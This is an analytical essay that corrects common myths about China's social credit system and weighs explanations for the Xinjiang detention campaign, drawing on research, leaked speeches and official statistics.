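Outside China, far more people have probably heard of the "social credit score" than of the IJOP or Sharp Eyes. In the fullest version of this belief, the government gives every citizen a score, which AI calculates from everything the person does, including purchases, online posts and behaviour in front of cameras. The score then determines what the person may do, such as board a plane, take a job or send a child to a good school.

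In *China's social credit score*, Vincent Brussee quotes claims about social credit scores from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education." This claim seems to merge two unrelated programmes. At least one Chinese city started its residents on 1,000 points, and officials in Xinjiang sent people to re-education camps, but different authorities ran the two programmes for different purposes.

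### What the belief gets wrong

No Chinese authority has given every citizen a score, and the government's founding plan did not call for one. Jamie Horsley, in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, traces part of the confusion about scores to the "social credit code" that every company and organisation receives. The code is a registration number, not a rating. Individuals already have a national identity number. Horsley adds that people who have never run a business, borrowed money, broken the law or defaulted on a court judgment are unlikely to be in the social credit database.

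The social credit system mostly deals with companies. Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, analysed 1,456 national and provincial documents for MERICS, a German institute that studies China. When the documents mentioned a target group, it was companies about 73 per cent of the time and individuals about 10 per cent.

The claim about AI is further from the truth than the claim about scores. The system's records are mostly licences, fines and court decisions that government offices already had. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and the consultant Kendra Schaefer, interviewed for Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!*, saw no indication that officials were pooling surveillance data for the system, and found that the rules call for ordinary spreadsheets. Some model cities published their lists as images. Many of these cities claimed to have collected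 more than a billion pieces of information, but Drinhausen and Brussee found at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. They called social credit the least digitised of China's monitoring programmes.

Officials impose penalties for particular offences, so nobody loses the right to fly because of a low score. Drinhausen and Brussee estimate that blacklists affect between 0.15 and 0.3 per cent of citizens a year, which is still two to four million people in a country of 1.4 billion.

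Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, reached a similar view in 2018. He described social credit as an ecosystem of initiatives with a shared logic and found it a fairly crude tool, though he warned that this could change.

### Shared records and the courts' blacklist

In the early 1990s, many rural people and small firms in China had no documented financial history, so banks could not easily judge whether to lend to them. Officials began working on credit ratings to solve this. From about 2011 they widened the project to deal with food scandals, fraud, pollution and other problems they blamed on a lack of trust. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to build a social credit system by 2020. By 2021, 47 institutions were involved in shaping it. The rules cover companies, individuals, charities and government offices, but exempt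 the party's own organisations.

The main mechanism is a blacklist that can bring penalties from several agencies. If a company sells tainted food, for example, the food regulator fines it and records the fine under the company's code. If the offence is serious, the regulator also puts the company on a blacklist published on the national website Credit China. Other agencies have signed agreements to add their own penalties, so the company may lose access to public contracts. It may also struggle to get approval to trade securities, an example from Daum's *Untrustworthy* (Verfassungsblog, 2019). The company's legal representative and the staff directly responsible can face penalties too. To get off the list after a serious offence, the company has to apply for "credit repair". Agencies also keep "red lists" of firms and people with good records, who may get faster service.

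This goes well beyond what the food regulator could do alone. The official slogan is that anyone untrustworthy in one place should face restrictions everywhere. But the process starts with a specific breach of the law, and officials in several agencies have to check a list and act on it.

The courts run the blacklist that affects individuals most. It names people who have ignored a court order to pay a debt or fine that the court believes they could afford. In the cities that Drinhausen and Brussee studied, these defaulters accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of blacklistings.

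The famous travel bans come from this list. Defaulters cannot buy plane tickets until they pay, and they face limits on premium services and other expensive purchases. China's National Public Credit Information Centre reported that by the end of 2018 the bans had stopped people from buying plane tickets about 17.5 million times and train tickets about 5.5 million times. These figures count refused purchases, so one debtor could be counted many times. Chinese lawyers still argue about how far such bans should go and how long they should last.

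### Cities that did score their residents

Some local governments did experiment with scores. Suining reportedly took points off people who petitioned the government or posted certain comments online. Suzhou planned to penalise cheating in online games, and Rongcheng, in Shandong province, planned to penalise littering and jaywalking. Brussee writes that state media later criticised many of these pilots, and that others never started.

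The most detailed evidence comes from a city that the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas call "Meritown" to protect their sources. They studied its 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from a research centre at Stanford University, summarises their findings.

Meritown, which has about a million people, gave every adult a score tied to their national identity number. Everyone started with 1,000 points and could move between eight grades, from AAA to D. The rulebook had 389 rules, of which 124 rewarded behaviour and 265 punished it. Police and banks supplied some of the data, while village and neighbourhood staff reported on behaviour such as how people disposed of their rubbish. Residents with the top grade got a discount on heating bills, and police monitored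 those with a D.

The 71 most serious offences lowered a person's grade immediately. A quarter of these were political, more than any other type, and two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. A person who lost 50 points for abusing a family member could earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. Government staff faced more detailed rules than other residents and could lose points for playing cards at work, but they also had far more ways to earn points back.

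Meritown is an exception to the claim that local scores were harmless. About a third of the offences that changed scores there had no basis in existing law, although Daum wrote in 2019 that local schemes took points off only for breaking legal obligations. But Meritown was an extreme case. Only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities had a scheme of this kind, and Meritown's tracked a wider range of behaviour than any other.

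Most schemes attracted little interest. In Xiamen about 5 per cent of residents had activated an account, in Wuhu 1.5 per cent and in Hangzhou 15 per cent. The schemes resembled airline loyalty programmes, offering small perks to people who joined.

### How the belief took hold

Some early reports were fairly accurate. ChinaFile's *Why Are There No Credit Scores in China?* (2014) cited a state media report that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planning agency, wanted a nationwide electronic system by 2017 to track each citizen's credit history. That description could also fit a credit bureau in another country. ChinaFile's *Is Big Data Increasing Beijing's Capacity for Control?* (2016) treated credit scoring as part of a wider use of big data that put ordinary people "squarely in the digital spotlight".

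The State Council gave the fears some support in late 2016, when it wrote that it would "explore the establishment of a personal integrity score management system". Cities were already testing scores, and many foreign journalists assumed that a single national system would start in 2020, the end date of the 2014 plan.

Meanwhile a private company was giving millions of people an actual score. Sesame Credit, which belongs to Ant Financial, the finance arm of the online retailer Alibaba, rates customers who opt in, using their shopping as well as their financial history. People with good ratings get perks and easier credit. When reporters for The Nation visited Hangzhou, Sesame Credit was popular there, but nobody they spoke to had heard of the city's own scheme.

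In 2015 the central bank allowed eight companies, including Sesame Credit, to seek licences as credit reporting agencies, but none qualified. The government eventually kept the big technology companies out of the official system, partly because it feared a public backlash. Many foreign accounts still treated the companies' systems and the government's as one, and wrongly reported that the government graded people's shopping. The Chinese term for credit reporting is also often translated as "credit scoring", which added to the confusion.

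On 4 October 2018 the American vice president, Mike Pence, called social credit "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Horsley wrote her article in response. She pointed out that such claims seemed plausible because much else was true, including that China was increasing surveillance and leaving less room for free speech and religion.

Corrections like hers did not end the belief. *An Analysis of China's Social Credit System* (Lovas, 2024) still described it as a framework to "evaluate and regulate the behaviour of its 1.4 billion citizens and businesses". That could loosely describe a law enforcement system, but most readers would probably take it to mean that everybody has a score.

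### Limits from Beijing and a law that has not arrived

By 2019 the central government had declared that cities could not use scores to punish people and that only formal legal documents could justify a penalty. Wenzhou, which had made ambitious plans in 2014, introduced a scheme that only gave rewards. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and dropped the punishments. In December 2021 the authorities also narrowed the kinds of behaviour the system could record. Liu and Rona-Tas finished their fieldwork in 2022, so it is unclear how much of Meritown's scheme survived.

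According to 9DASHLINE's *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?*, a national law was meant to unify the separate initiatives. The legislature listed research on one in its 2018 plan, and officials circulated an internal draft in 2020. In November 2022 the NDRC and the central bank published a draft for public comment. Table.Media's *New social credit law* (2022) called this draft a "trial balloon" that could still change considerably.

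In March 2025 the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a guideline on social credit with 23 measures. International Intrigue, a newsletter, described it as a push towards "a single, more unified national system". ChoZan's *China's Social Credit System in 2025* summarises the measures as unifying credit rules and the national market. Applying the same blacklist rules across the country would not give anyone a score.

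The social credit law has stalled. NPC Observer's tracking page for the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's plan for the year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for further debate, 19 for a first reading, and a long list of projects still in preparation. AI is among the projects in preparation, but a social credit law is in none of the three groups. It is also not among the bills named in *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), NPC Observer's preview of the August session.

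As of autumn 2026, the system still runs on thousands of separate regulations. The delay in passing a law suggests that Beijing is not rushing to build a national score, but it also leaves people without the clear definitions and stronger rights of appeal that a good law could provide.

### Penalties that reached the wrong people

The blacklists have harmed people without using scores, including debtors' children who owed nothing themselves. Some state schools refused to admit children whose parents were on the debtors' list. One university wrongly denied a student his place because his father had not repaid a bank loan.

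Penalties can also be out of proportion. Companies that had failed to pay small fines, in one case 600 yuan, were put on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on loans worth billions. During the pandemic, some cities blacklisted people for not wearing a mask. Chinese news outlets criticised several such decisions as arbitrary.

Getting off a list can be difficult. Horsley found that agencies did not always tell people they were on one or give them a chance to object. One man was removed from the blacklist, but his bank never heard about it, and he found this out only when it turned down his credit card application. Drinhausen and Brussee cite a Chinese newspaper survey in which 83.9 per cent of respondents feared that an agency might blacklist them without their knowledge.

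Officials have sometimes used the system against people who criticised or resisted them. In Inner Mongolia, a northern region with a large ethnic minority, they threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin. Officials in Anqing, one of the model cities, blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" after he posted a video of an ambulance taking away a suspected Covid patient. Few such cases are known abroad. But officials can use social credit to enforce any Chinese law, including censorship rules, so each new restriction on speech gives them another reason to blacklist people.

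### Why so many Chinese people approve

Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users in 2018. About 80 per cent approved of social credit systems and about 1 per cent disapproved. Support was strongest among older, richer, better-educated and urban people. Most respondents used a commercial product such as Sesame Credit, and only a small minority said they belonged to a government scheme, so many may have been thinking of commercial products similar to loyalty cards when they expressed approval.

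State media also cite approval of more than 80 per cent, according to International Intrigue's *China's new social credit rules just dropped*. Respondents in China have reason to be careful because they cannot be sure who will read their answers. About a fifth of Kostka's sample neither approved nor disapproved, and some of them may have been politely declining to answer. The official press also rarely mentions how the state could misuse the system, so even honest answers may rest on very incomplete information.

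Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao later tested the effect of that missing information on 750 college students in three regions of China. Telling students about the system's potential for repression significantly reduced their support, but emphasising that it helped maintain social order did not increase it.

This experiment is also some evidence that at least some students were giving their real opinions, not just answering out of fear. Students who were hiding their views to stay safe should have become more careful after reading about repression and claimed to approve at least as much as before. Instead, support fell. The students do not represent the whole country, but the result suggests that approval would be lower if Chinese people could read freely about the system's potential for abuse.

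### Could the records be joined later?

China has no national score in 2026, but it could have one in 2030, and no independent court or opposition party could stop it. The government holds enormous amounts of information about its citizens, mostly under identity numbers that would make it easy to combine. Horsley herself wrote that a national score based on opaque algorithms "cannot be ruled out".

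AI would remove some of the practical obstacles. Drinhausen and Brussee found that for some industry blacklists only 10 to 25 per cent of records reached the central database, partly because definitions and formats were inconsistent. Current language models are good at reading scanned tables, matching names and turning untidy text into standard records, so they could do much of this work cheaply.

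China has also linked records quickly when it wanted to. Early in the pandemic, regions set different standards for their health codes and could not easily share data. The government and technology companies solved much of this problem as they extended the codes. The red codes that kept some bank customers from protesting in Zhengzhou did not depend on any social credit score.

In autumn 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral student in law at Sichuan University, warned in a state-funded study that AI could turn social credit into large-scale surveillance of people's behaviour, according to UA.News' *Chinese scholar warns AI could turn social rating into surveillance*. He argued that a low rating could affect how hospitals, lenders and public offices treated someone, even if it did not formally take away any right.

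There are already proposals for systems that judge people by character. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent in which Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's models to predict "social governance incidents". The inputs would include a person's "personality traits" and "exposure to negative cultural influences". This is only a proposal, and the university did not specify how to collect such data. But the patent and the "political risk" profiles that Geedge Networks was developing together suggest that some Chinese institutions are interested in assessing people this way.

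Even with AI to clean up bad data, agencies could still refuse to share it. The 47 institutions have partly conflicting aims, and central orders to cooperate have not fully overcome their reluctance. Beijing also gave up on penal scores because they were controversial and punished people for conduct unrelated to credit, reasons that had little to do with computing power. Brussee adds that officials would learn very little from a single score covering everything. Alibaba, for example, had the highest possible rating in Zhejiang province while the government was investigating its monopolistic behaviour.

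He also argues that Beijing does not need to score everyone, because most people cause it no trouble and it has covert tools to use against the few who do. That is convincing at current costs. If AI made it almost free to examine each person's records, watching only a few would save little. Even then, the authorities might have little use for a score. If an AI system could read a person's whole file, police could ask it specific questions, such as whether the person had recently met a known activist, and the answers would be more useful to them than a number. The reply is therefore a strong warning about joined records but a weaker prediction of a national score.

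### What social credit adds to the forecast from Xinjiang

The history of social credit gives the forecast some support. The party-state openly aims to use shared data to make people and companies obey its rules. When it let local officials design their own scores, some officials used them to punish people for lawful petitioning. If AI gave every local government better tools, more such abuses would be likely.

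The central leadership restricted penal scores after criticism in its own media, although it could have expanded them. This is evidence against the view that only a lack of capacity has ever held the party back. But the restraint applied to a public system that could affect the Han majority. Detention in Xinjiang was at its peak just as Beijing was turning against scores, and police systems such as the IJOP, which many people confuse with social credit, expanded with far fewer limits.

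Because the national score is a myth, it is a poor argument to use alongside the evidence from Xinjiang. Beijing already dismisses leaked documents about the camps as fabrications, and a false claim from its critics makes that easier. A reader who learns that the score doesn't exist may reasonably wonder what else in the case is exaggerated. Daum also worried that the caricature was drawing attention away from the crisis in Xinjiang.

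In Xinjiang, officials chose particular ethnic groups as suspects, and human beings decided whom to detain. The closest thing to a national score was the region's 100-point risk scale, which covered only Xinjiang. The myth of a national score also misdescribes this repression by implying that a machine controls all 1.4 billion people in China in the same way, and therefore that AI has already done most of what the forecast predicts.

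## Why the campaign happened, and whether Xinjiang was an exception

Beijing turned against punitive scores for the general public while officials in Xinjiang were filling the camps. The party may therefore treat Uyghurs as a special case, and a forecast of how it would use powerful AI depends partly on its reasons for doing so.

Researchers explain the campaign in three main ways. Some think the central leadership has a lasting aim of assimilating the Uyghurs and controlling them before anyone resists. Others think Beijing was reacting to what it saw as a growing terrorist threat and would ease off once the threat had passed. Still others think Chen Quanguo, the regional party secretary from 2016 to 2021, went much further than Beijing had intended. Most scholars combine these explanations, but they have different implications for the future. If the campaign was a reaction to terrorism,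 similar campaigns would mainly target groups linked to attacks, and if Chen overreached, a repeat would depend on whom Beijing picks to run a region.

### What Xi told the party in May 2014

The Strike Hard Campaign began in May 2014. On 28 and 29 May, Xi Jinping, Premier Li Keqiang and Yu Zhengsheng, the head of the party's coordinating group on Xinjiang, spoke at a closed meeting about the region. The party circulated their speeches as a secret document. *The Xinjiang Papers* (Zenz, 2021) introduces and translates parts of them for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London that had received a leaked copy. The copy is probably genuine, because Zenz found that it contains sentences The New York Times had quoted from its own copy and others that state media had published in 2014.

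Xi said that economic growth had not made Xinjiang stable, and gave Yugoslavia as an example of a country that broke up despite good living standards. He wanted a "crushing blow" against violent terrorists, to gain time to solve the region's deeper problems. He said terrorism had "seeds" abroad, "soil" at home and a "market" online, and warned that militants trained in Syria and Afghanistan could attack Xinjiang at any time. He complained that the region's intelligence work was weak and called for police to compare huge amounts of data. But he added that informants, not technology, had found Osama bin Laden.

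Much of the speech was about people who had done nothing violent. Xi worried that Han and Uyghurs lived apart, and he wanted more people from Xinjiang's minorities to study, work and live in other parts of China. He said children should "learn in school, live in school, and grow up in school". He thought jobs in companies would help people resist religious extremism and absorb Chinese culture without noticing. Li said about three million people in the region needed work and that "evildoers" could easily exploit people with nothing to do.

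Other passages are more moderate. Xi told officials that it was "one-sided and even wrong" to want to eliminate Islam, and he condemned ethnic discrimination. He defended the system of regional autonomy and called it a political mistake to play down ethnic differences, which he expected to fade over a long period. Zenz reads the remarks on Islam as realism about how long religions survive, not as support for them. That reading seems fair, since Xi also wanted officials to promote a secular atmosphere. But the moderate passages make it harder to read the speech as a plan for what happened in 2017.

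### The evidence for a lasting aim

Several of Xi's proposals became policy, including expanding boarding schools and sending more people away to work. Officials also repeated his language when they built the camps. In March 2017 propaganda officials in Kashgar described re-education as free hospital treatment for people infected with extremist ideas. They quoted Xi's comparison of terrorism to cancer cells and said people needed treatment even if they had not committed any violence.

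Some of these ideas are older than the attacks of 2013 and 2014. The party began sending teenagers from Xinjiang to boarding schools in other provinces in 2000. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, used the phrase "ethnic interaction, exchanges and blending" in 2010, although Xi made it much more prominent. James Leibold, an Australian scholar of China's ethnic policy, argued soon after the 2014 meeting that it marked a turn towards "ethnic mingling". He wrote this more than two years before Chen arrived.

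The anthropologist Darren Byler adds an economic motive in his book *Terror Capitalism*. Technology companies earned money from state surveillance contracts and factories gained cheap workers, so some reasons to continue the campaign would remain even if terrorism fell.

The central leadership was fairly clearly responsible for the campaign. David Tobin of the University of Sheffield, who reviewed Zenz's work, told VICE World News that policy in Xinjiang "is ordered by the center", though he doubted that Xi knew which methods of torture officials were using. In his closed-door speech of June 2018, which supports the higher detention estimates, the minister of public security credited Xi with directing the campaign.

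The weak point in this argument is the link between Xi's words and the camps. Chinese officials quote the leader to justify almost anything, so the Kashgar text proves that they borrowed his phrases but doesn't prove that he had told them to detain people who had broken no law. When Xi said in 2014 that "those who should be seized should be seized", he was talking about lawbreakers. If he already wanted mass internment, it is odd that almost three years passed before it began. The speeches are strong evidence that the leadership wanted assimilation, but much weaker evidence that it had decided how much force to use.

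### The evidence for a terrorist threat

Beijing explains the campaign as prevention, which New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China’s ‘Preventive Counterterrorism’ in Xinjiang* describes as a strategy to spot early signs of radicalisation and educate people before they attack. Xi also told officials to copy parts of America's "war on terror", according to The China Project's *Xi Jinping on Xinjiang in leaked documents* (2019). He said this in private, which suggests that the leadership really feared terrorism and did not invent the threat as an excuse to give foreigners.

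Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici made the most careful version of this argument in the journal International Security in 2020. They asked why the repression changed so much in early 2017, although Chinese police had already treated Uyghurs harshly for years. They found that between 2014 and 2016 Chinese leaders saw signs of growing contact between Uyghurs and militant groups in South-East Asia and the Middle East, above all in Syria. The contacts were limited, but leaders feared that they could spread violence back into Xinjiang, a fear the three explain without defending. If almost anyone might be "infected", officials would want to re-educate large numbers of people who had not yet done anything.

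Their account explains particularly well why the IJOP bulletins and the Aksu list treat foreign travel, foreign nationality and even phone calls from abroad as grounds for suspicion. Officials looking for links to militants would have reason to flag all three.

It explains the choice of targets much less well. Only about one in ten people on the Aksu list were there for terrorism or extremism, and courts also imprisoned people whose work had nothing to do with violence. Grose describes the cases of Rahilä Dawut, an internationally known scholar who received a life sentence for "splittism", and the pop singer Ablajan Ayup, who received 11 years. Sean Roberts, an American anthropologist, argues in *The War on the Uyghurs* that Beijing greatly exaggerated the organised threat and that harsh policing provoked some of the violence it was meant to stop.

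A suicide bomber attacked the Chinese embassy in Kyrgyzstan on 30 August 2016, and Kyrgyz officials blamed militants linked to Syria. The attack could have strengthened support for a crackdown, but it doesn't explain Chen's appointment, which Beijing had made the day before.

A continuing threat from Uyghur fighters abroad might explain tight borders and close attention to returning travellers, but it is a much less plausible reason to put seven-year-olds in boarding schools. A defender of this explanation could say that the threat never passed, since Syria's new rulers brought Uyghur fighters into their army after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Reuters reported in 2025 that about 3,500 foreign fighters, mainly Uyghurs, would join one new division.

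### How much was Chen Quanguo's doing

Mass detention began about eight months after Chen arrived. He brought dense street policing from Tibet and, according to documents The New York Times published, told officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". The authorities punished a county leader who had quietly released thousands of detainees. All this suggests Chen made the campaign faster and larger.

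Much of the preparation came before Chen took over, however. CETC announced its contract for the predictive policing programme in March 2016. According to Zenz, Xinjiang hired more police and security staff between 2014 and 2016 than in the previous ten years, and parts of the region already had early forms of re-education in 2014. Chen's predecessor, Zhang Chunxian, described Xinjiang as being in a painful period of treatment. Xi adopted the phrase, so the central leadership was taking ideas from regional officials as well as giving them direction.

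Chen's time in Tibet is the best test of this explanation. He ran the region for five years with many of the same methods but, as far as researchers can tell, without mass camps. The difference must therefore come from conditions in Xinjiang or from what Beijing wanted there.

Beijing also had plenty of opportunities to restrain Chen. Instead, it promoted him to the Politburo, the party's top 25 or so leaders, in October 2017, when detention was growing quickly, and left him in Xinjiang for another four years. The leadership may not have chosen every detail in advance, but it saw the results and rewarded him.

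### What Beijing eased and what it kept

Officials have relaxed some of the most visible controls. When Associated Press reporters visited in 2021, most of the razor wire around public buildings was gone and there were fewer checkpoints. Chen was still in charge then, so the easing cannot have been a correction by his successor. The government now promotes Xinjiang as a holiday destination and counted about 300 million tourist visits in 2024, many of them by Chinese travellers who would have disliked constant identity checks.

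The programmes that Xi described in 2014 have continued. The largest is labour transfer, in which officials arrange jobs for rural people away from home. The regional government said it transferred 3.17 million "surplus" rural workers in 2021. Two years earlier it had counted only 2.59 million surplus workers in total, so the 2021 figure probably includes some people more than once. It also includes people who moved only a short distance. By a narrower official count, 221,000 people from poor households in southern Xinjiang found work outside their home towns with government help between 2018 and June 2020.

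Migration for work is common across China and some Uyghurs want these jobs, so the question is whether they can refuse. Shao Xiangli, the village official whose diary Grose quotes, wrote in March 2018 that seven or eight villagers had come to him in one day and that none was willing to go. He dismissed their reasons as lies. Two months later, still short of his target, he wrote that the policy had changed from "forcefully promote" to something more half-hearted. In 2020, officials in another village assigned work by age. If a household had at least two workers, one stayed nearby and the other went away, and those under 30 were to leave Xinjiang so that they could "break free from old habits and mindsets".

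The last phrase is hard to explain as poverty relief. Researchers at Nankai University who studied the transfers in 2019 listed a lower density of Uyghurs in Xinjiang among the benefits. Meanwhile officials have organised workers to move to Xinjiang. One county in Yunnan, in south-western China, sent groups of 200, 800 and 653 between 2023 and 2025. These groups are small, but they undermine the claim that Uyghurs have to leave simply because the region has no work.

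Boarding schools affect younger people. Grose calculated from official figures that in Niya, a county where over 90 per cent of registered residents are Uyghur, about 28 per cent of primary pupils and more than 60 per cent of lower secondary pupils were boarders in 2024. Guma county had 27,569 boarders, 12,070 of them at primary level. Attendance is officially voluntary, and rural boarding schools exist all over China because villages are far apart. But the authorities have merged many village schools into boarding schools, so some parents have no practical alternative. Most teaching is in Mandarin, and boarders do not go home to a Uyghur-speaking family in the evening.

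Xi returned to Xinjiang in September 2025 for the autonomous region's seventieth anniversary and called for a stronger sense of the Chinese nation as one community. The national legislature wrote that idea into the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which took effect in July 2026. Human Rights Watch says the law formalised existing policies to erase minority rights, and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, expressed concern about it in June. The law covers the whole country, including minorities with no recent record of terrorism.

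### Why officials closed the camps

The closure of the camps in 2019 looks like the best evidence that the campaign was temporary, but it has several possible explanations.

One explanation for the camps' closure is that the leadership thought they had worked. In leaked speeches, officials described a five-year plan beginning in 2017, with conditions close to normal after three years and complete stability after five. That fits the closures and the government's announcement that all trainees had "graduated". It also fits the long prison sentences, because officials who thought most people were now reformed could keep the rest locked up.

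The camps were also expensive, because they needed buildings, food and guards and took working adults out of the local economy. Factories and boarding schools would have let the authorities supervise many of the same people while the adults earned wages.

Foreign exposure is the third possible reason. Shohrat Zakir, the regional chairman, announced the "graduation" on 9 December 2019, a few weeks after newspapers published the Xinjiang Papers and the China Cables, and days after the US House of Representatives passed a bill on Uyghur rights. Publicity may have affected the timing of the announcement, but he had already said in July that most people had left. Foreign pressure could also explain why officials relied more on prisons, which every country has and which are easier to defend in public.

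All three reasons are compatible with a lasting aim. If the threat had passed, we would also expect early releases from prison and a return of Uyghur-language teaching, but researchers have not reported either happening on a large scale.

### The dispute over genocide

Many governments and researchers agree that China has committed grave crimes in Xinjiang but disagree about whether these include genocide. Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts it lists include not only killing but also imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group.

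Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half in two years, from 15.88 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019, according to official statistics cited by OHCHR. In 2018 the region recorded 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with about 32 in China as a whole. In a 2021 study for ASPI, Nathan Ruser and James Leibold found that the fall in births was concentrated where Uyghurs and other minorities lived. In counties where these groups made up at least 90 per cent of the population, the birth rate fell by an average of 56.5 per cent in one year.

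Part of the fall in births would have happened without any targeting. In 2017 Xinjiang stopped allowing minority couples more children than Han couples, and detention separated many husbands and wives. But officials also sent people to camps for having too many children, which made the birth limits far more frightening than they were elsewhere.

The Uyghur Tribunal, a panel with no legal power, concluded in December 2021 that China had committed genocide. Its chair, Geoffrey Nice, had led the prosecution of the former Serbian president Slobodan Milošević, and Beijing refused to take part. The tribunal found no evidence of mass killing and based its conclusion only on birth prevention, reasoning that the policies would make the future Uyghur population much smaller than it would otherwise have been and that the leadership intended this. The American government had already declared a genocide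 in January 2021, although Foreign Policy magazine reported that the State Department's own lawyers thought there was too little evidence to prove it.

In 2021, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International each found crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, but neither made a finding of genocide. Human Rights Watch said it had not documented the intent that genocide requires. William Schabas, a leading scholar of genocide law, and the economist Jeffrey Sachs argued that the allegations of abuse were credible but did not amount to genocide.

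The main legal obstacle to a finding of genocide is how courts infer intent. When there is no explicit order, the International Court of Justice has required that an intent to destroy the group be the only reasonable conclusion from the pattern of conduct. In Xinjiang there are other reasonable conclusions. The leadership may have wanted fewer Uyghur births to assimilate Uyghurs, reduce poverty or make the south easier to control. A government can have one of these motives and also intend to destroy a group, so they make genocide harder to prove but do not rule it out.

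The leaked speeches do not settle whether the campaign was legally genocide. Zenz argues that southern Xinjiang has too little water for mass Han migration, so the state must reduce Uyghur population growth if it wants to change the ethnic balance. Li Keqiang discussed the water shortage, but in the passages Zenz quotes he did not connect it to births. According to The Irish Times' *Leaked papers link Xinjiang crackdown with China leadership*, Zenz sees in the documents a long-term intent to commit "cultural genocide" to protect the party's rule. Cultural genocide means destroying a people's way of life, and the Genocide Convention's drafters left it out. Even if Zenz is right about the leadership's long-term aim, the legal crime may have been something other than genocide.

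Beijing denies all of it. It points out that the Uyghur population in Xinjiang rose from about 10 million in 2010 to 11.6 million in 2020, and attributes the later fall in births to equal enforcement of family planning, later marriage and better education. Most of that growth took place before births collapsed, so it is weak evidence about policy after 2017. In January 2021 the Chinese embassy in Washington defended the campaign by claiming that the fight against extremism had freed Uyghur women from being "baby-making machines", which credited the campaign with the fall in births.

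The finding of crimes against humanity is better supported than that of genocide, and it is enough for the forecast. Stronger AI would be dangerous in the hands of a government that would detain a tenth of an ethnic group's adults to change how they think, even if the government did not also want to reduce the group's numbers.

### Other groups the party has seen as threats

If Xinjiang was an exception, the party should have treated other groups it feared very differently. Its record with them is mixed.

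The most similar earlier campaign targeted Falun Gong, whose followers were mostly Han. In April 1999 about 10,000 of them gathered outside the leadership's compound in Beijing to ask for official recognition. The party banned the movement that July and set up an office to destroy it. Police sent many thousands of followers to labour camps and other centres without trial, and pressed them to renounce their beliefs. Officials called this "transformation through education", the same term they later used in Xinjiang. Jiang Zemin led the party then, and the movement had carried out no armed attacks. The case is evidence that mass re-education did not begin with Xi, and that the party will use it without a terrorist threat and against people who are not minorities.

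Protests and riots spread across the Tibetan plateau in 2008. The authorities later built checkpoints and police stations and put most children in boarding schools. In 2023 three UN experts said the schools affected about a million Tibetan children and threatened their culture. Assimilation policy in Tibet is much like that in Xinjiang, but without the camps. Tibetans have a revered leader abroad, the Dalai Lama, but no recent history of organised attacks on civilians, so fear of terrorism may explain much of the difference in detention.

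Mongols are less than a fifth of the population in Inner Mongolia. When the authorities replaced Mongolian with Mandarin in several school subjects in 2020, tens of thousands of parents and students joined a boycott. Police published photographs of protesters and offered rewards for identifying them, and officials threatened people's jobs. The boycott collapsed within weeks without the authorities resorting to camps, and they kept the new policy.

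Hong Kong's protests in 2019 were much larger, and police arrested more than 10,000 people. After Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020, police arrested a few hundred more under security laws, including most of the leading opposition politicians. Beijing shut down organised opposition in a city of about 7.5 million people without trying to change every resident's beliefs. Many of the protesters could leave, and banks and foreign companies would have noticed mass internment at once.

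The party has usually been selective with Han critics too. In July 2015 police questioned or detained around 300 human rights lawyers and activists, and in 2023 a court sentenced the civil rights campaigner Xu Zhiyong to 14 years in prison, but the authorities did not prosecute everyone who agreed with them.

The party seems to use mass rather than selective repression when it treats belonging to a group, or holding its beliefs, as dangerous in itself and thinks that removing the leaders will not be enough. Both conditions held for Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. In Hong Kong and Inner Mongolia, punishing organisers and frightening the rest worked. Violence by members of the group seems to increase the scale of repression, since the party detained a far larger share of Uyghurs than of any other group, but mass repression can happen without it. This pattern rests on only a few cases, and Tibet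 does not fit neatly into either category.

Xinjiang was exceptional in scale but much less so in aim. This suggests that the party could come to see another belief or identity as dangerous, as it did in 1999 with Falun Gong, a popular breathing practice. It does not suggest that Beijing would put ordinary Han citizens in camps if it had better software.

### How much later events should change a reader's mind

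We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how strongly events since 2019 support each of the three explanations. We give each explanation a starting probability. When something new happens, we multiply each probability by the chance of that event if the explanation were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. An event matters only if it was much more likely under some explanations than under others.

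All the numbers below are invented for illustration. In this example, only one explanation can be the main cause, and the starting probabilities are 40 per cent for a lasting aim, 40 per cent for the terrorist threat and 20 per cent for overreach by Chen.

| Event | Chance if lasting aim | Chance if threat | Chance if overreach | Belief afterwards (aim / threat / overreach) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
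| Officials close the camps and remove checkpoints | 60% | 80% | 80% | 33 / 44 / 22 |
| Beijing replaces Chen after five years | 50% | 50% | 60% | 32 / 43 / 26 |
| Labour transfers and boarding schools continue for years | 90% | 30% | 30% | 58 / 26 / 16 |
| A national law promotes assimilation | 60% | 30% | 30% | 74 / 16 / 10 |

In the first row, the three products are 24, 32 and 16, which add up to 72, so the probability of a lasting aim is 24 divided by 72, or 33 per cent. The figures in the last row apply once the reader knows that the programmes have continued. A government that kept them would be more likely to pass such a law, so treating the two events as unrelated would count some of the same evidence twice.

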